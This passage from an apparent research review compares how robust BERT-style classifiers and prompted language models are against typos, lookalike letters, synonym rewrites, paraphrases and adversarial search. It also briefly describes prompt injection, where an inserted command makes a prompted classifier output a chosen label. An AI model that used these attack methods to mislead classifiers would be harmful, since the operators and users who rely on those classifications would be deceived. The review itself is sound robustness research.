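That forecast goes well beyond the data. The largest Pythia model in the study has 11.6 billion parameters, and the researchers adversarially trained Qwen2.5 models only up to 7 billion. The slope was also worse for the developer when the attacker used a method or position that the training had not covered. However, GCG needs a lot of compute to produce training examples, and a method that needs less might improve the slope. The developer also spends compute on training only once, while an attacker who optimises a new string for every text spends it each time.

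### Models of similar design with different training text

A model's training data can affect its robustness even when its design is familiar. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, fine-tuned five models related to BERT to classify the sentiment of Arabic tweets. Their results show how much models can differ in robustness for reasons other than size, although none of the five is a large language model.

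One attack added diacritics, the marks that indicate vowels in Arabic. Another replaced letters with ones that differ by little more than a dot. The table shows accuracy before and after adversarial training.

| Model | No attack | Diacritics | Diacritics, after training | Lookalike letters | Lookalike letters, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 23% | 0% | 21% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 30% | 17% | 34% |
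| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 56% | 48% | 57% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 73% | 73% | 79% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 96% | 86% | 90% |

AraBERT is five points less accurate than MARBERT without an attack, but the difference grows to 92 points when diacritics are added. Alajmi and colleagues think MARBERT withstood the lookalike letters because its original training data included many dialects and tweets in mixed scripts. AraBERT was trained mainly on standard written Arabic.

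The diacritics attack is easy to undo in this case because the original tweets had no diacritics. Deleting the marks before classification would restore the text exactly.

In a third attack, a language model paraphrased the tweets. All five models received the same paraphrases, and accuracy fell to between 11% and 28%. These figures are hard to interpret because guessing between two labels would usually be right about half the time. Accuracy far below that suggests that the attackers kept paraphrases that had already fooled a model, or that many paraphrases reversed the sentiment. The second explanation is a serious possibility because an automatic measure gave the original and paraphrased tweets an average similarity of only 0.39.

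Fine-tuned models can also look safe when the edits used to test them are too weak. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, fine-tuned DistilBERT to recognise spam text messages and then altered a small set of them with a fixed list of changes, such as writing "netw0rk" and adding "Thanks for your time." None of the changes made the model reclassify a spam message as legitimate. Hummel and colleagues did not search for changes that would fool the model, so their experiment doesn't show how well the model would withstand an attacker who did.

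### Random typos in requests to prompted models

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) is the broadest recent test of prompted classifiers. It covers 41 models that anyone can download, with 135 million to 9 billion parameters. In intent classification, a model decides what a user wants, such as setting an alarm in the request "Set an alarm for 7am". The test was zero-shot, meaning that the prompt listed the labels but gave no worked examples.

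The researchers altered 500 requests to a voice assistant in four ways. The requests averaged seven words and belonged to 60 classes. The results below are for the 28 models that classified more than 30% of the unaltered requests correctly.

| Change to the requests | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| All letters in lower case | None for any model |
| Punctuation removed | Under 2 points either way |
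| Adjacent words swapped at random | Average loss of 2.2 points, at most 6.4 |
| Random letters replaced, added or dropped | Losses from 1.3 to 25.9 points |

Typos did the most damage, and their effect varied most between models. Changing the text to lower case had exactly zero effect on 28 models, which suggests that the requests contained few capitals and makes the result weak evidence that the models handle lower case well.

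The typos affected models of nearly the same size very differently. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.3 points, Qwen2-7B-Instruct lost 11.7, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 25.9. All three have about 7 billion parameters, so parameter count can't explain these differences.

Accuracy on clean requests didn't predict robustness either. Typos reduced the accuracy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the most accurate model on clean requests, from 71.8% to about 60.1%, but reduced that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 62.4% to about 61.1%. On 500 requests, the one-point difference between their scores with typos could easily be due to chance, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wasn't clearly better even on misspelled requests. Judging by these figures alone, a developer who expects a mixture of clean and misspelled requests would do better with Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

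Ganesh and colleagues generated the typos only once for each request, so the models might rank differently with another set. The test format may also have affected some results, because each model could write at most 20 tokens and its answer had to match a label exactly. A smaller DeepSeek model scored zero because it used all 20 tokens on reasoning before it could answer. If typos made the 7-billion-parameter version write more before answering, the limit could account for some of its 25.9-point loss.

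### Size and typos in other languages

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied 18 models in 12 languages. Its program, MulTypo, imitates slips on each language's keyboard and leaves numbers unchanged. A word's chance of receiving a typo is proportional to the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to receive one as a four-letter word. Readers of English found 10 of 15 sentences with these typos natural, compared with about 5 of 15 when the typos were not based on the keyboard.

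The next table shows the share of their score that the instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following requests, lost with one typo for every ten words. The figures are averages over several tasks, including mathematics and translation.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
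| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger models did better in the Gemma and OLMo families, but size made no consistent difference in the Qwen family. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text, but neither it nor adding more examples to the prompt made the models more robust.

The task closest to text classification was XNLI, which uses sentence pairs and the same three labels as SNLI. Zhao and colleagues found it more resistant to typos than mathematics, and the Qwen models' scores hardly changed at the lowest typo rate. But a model can get a third of the XNLI answers right by guessing, whereas guessing rarely solves a mathematical problem. When a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters was tested in four languages, raising the typo rate from 10% to 70% lowered its XNLI score from 55.8% to 43.2%, removing more than half of its advantage over the 33% expected by chance.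 Its mathematics score fell from 53.8% to 38.8%, a relative loss of 28%.

Robustness also depended on the language. With a typo rate of 10%, the Gemma models lost 11.9% of their average score in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali, but 1.5% in German and nothing in English. The Qwen models lost 17.5% in Bengali and 5.6% in English. An English test may therefore overstate how well a classifier handles misspelled messages in other languages.

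Japanese typing adds another source of damage because people often type words in Latin letters, which software converts into Japanese characters. The software converts "sanka" into the word for participation, but it converts "sanak" into unrelated characters followed by a stray "k", so one typing mistake can destroy a whole word. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested such errors on 11 models with 384 multiple-choice questions.

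| Model | No typos | Two keys swapped | One wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, 0.5 billion parameters | 35.2% | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| Sarashina, 1 billion | 43.8% | 41.9% | 40.6% |
| Sarashina, 3 billion | 69.8% | 62.0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 70.8% | 64.3% | 61.5% |
| Average of all 11 models | 60.9% | 56.2% | 54.2% |

Whether larger models look more or less robust can depend on how the loss is measured. In percentage points, the largest Sarashina model seems the most fragile of the three, since it lost 6 to 8 points while the smallest lost about 2. But the smallest was only 10 points better than guessing among four answers, so it had little to lose. As a share of each model's advantage over guessing, the losses from a wrong key were 21%, 17% and 13%, from smallest to largest, which makes the largest look the most robust. For swapped keys, the losses were 19%, 10% and 17%,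 with no clear trend.

Replacing a word with another that sounds the same barely lowered accuracy, which averaged 60.5%. In one question, "currently" became "original sin", which has the same pronunciation in Japanese, and the model still answered correctly. Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the rest of the question supplied enough information. The effect may also have been small because few questions contained a word from their list of replacements.

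### Chosen edits against prompted models

None of these typo studies searched for the most damaging misspellings. Fewer studies test prompted models on edits chosen to cause errors, and those mostly swap in synonyms or rewrite the text instead of changing single letters.

*SEP-Attack* altered texts from AG News (topic classification) and Yelp (reviews) to fool a group of substitute models, then tested them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5. Transferred edits usually work less well than direct attacks, so this test gives only a lower estimate of what a direct search could do.

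*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) used one language model to rewrite texts so that another would misclassify them. The targets were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, and the tasks included spam detection. Some attacks succeeded on the first attempt. The method relies on a language model to check that each new text still resembles the original, and this check has the same problem as other automatic checks of meaning. Better models may not stop these attacks, because attackers can use them too.

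A prompted classifier receives both the developer's instruction and the text to be classified as words, so someone can insert an instruction to give a particular label. This attack, called prompt injection, does not apply in the same form to classifiers with a separate output layer. It differs from inserting "historic" or "boring" because the added words work as a command rather than as evidence for a class. In *From Insight to Exploit*, one prompt injection attack had little effect on GPT-4o and some effect on Llama-3-70B.

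The highest reported success rate comes from *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tested language models on a different task, giving scores in automated peer review. TextFooler, the synonym attack, succeeded up to 95% of the time against GPT-4o. GPT-4o and its smaller version were the easiest targets, while Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-3.1 were somewhat more resistant. But TextFooler's edits sometimes change the meaning, so some of the changed scores may have been justified. Scoring scientific writing also requires finer judgements than deciding whether a review is favourable.

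None of these studies attacked a frontier model from 2026, so they don't show how often a chosen misspelling or a single inserted word would change such a model's answer in sentiment or topic classification. BERT's figures can't be used as an estimate, because its tokenizer, training data and output layer are different. Even if a newer model handled random typos well, chosen ones might still change its answers, since BERT withstood most random typos but not a thorough search for harmful ones.

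Researchers could directly measure how often single-letter edits change a large language model's answer. A one-sentence film review allows roughly 1,000 such edits under the rules used in attacks on BERT, so testing every edit to 500 reviews would take about half a million short queries. Human readers would need to check only the edits that changed the model's answer.
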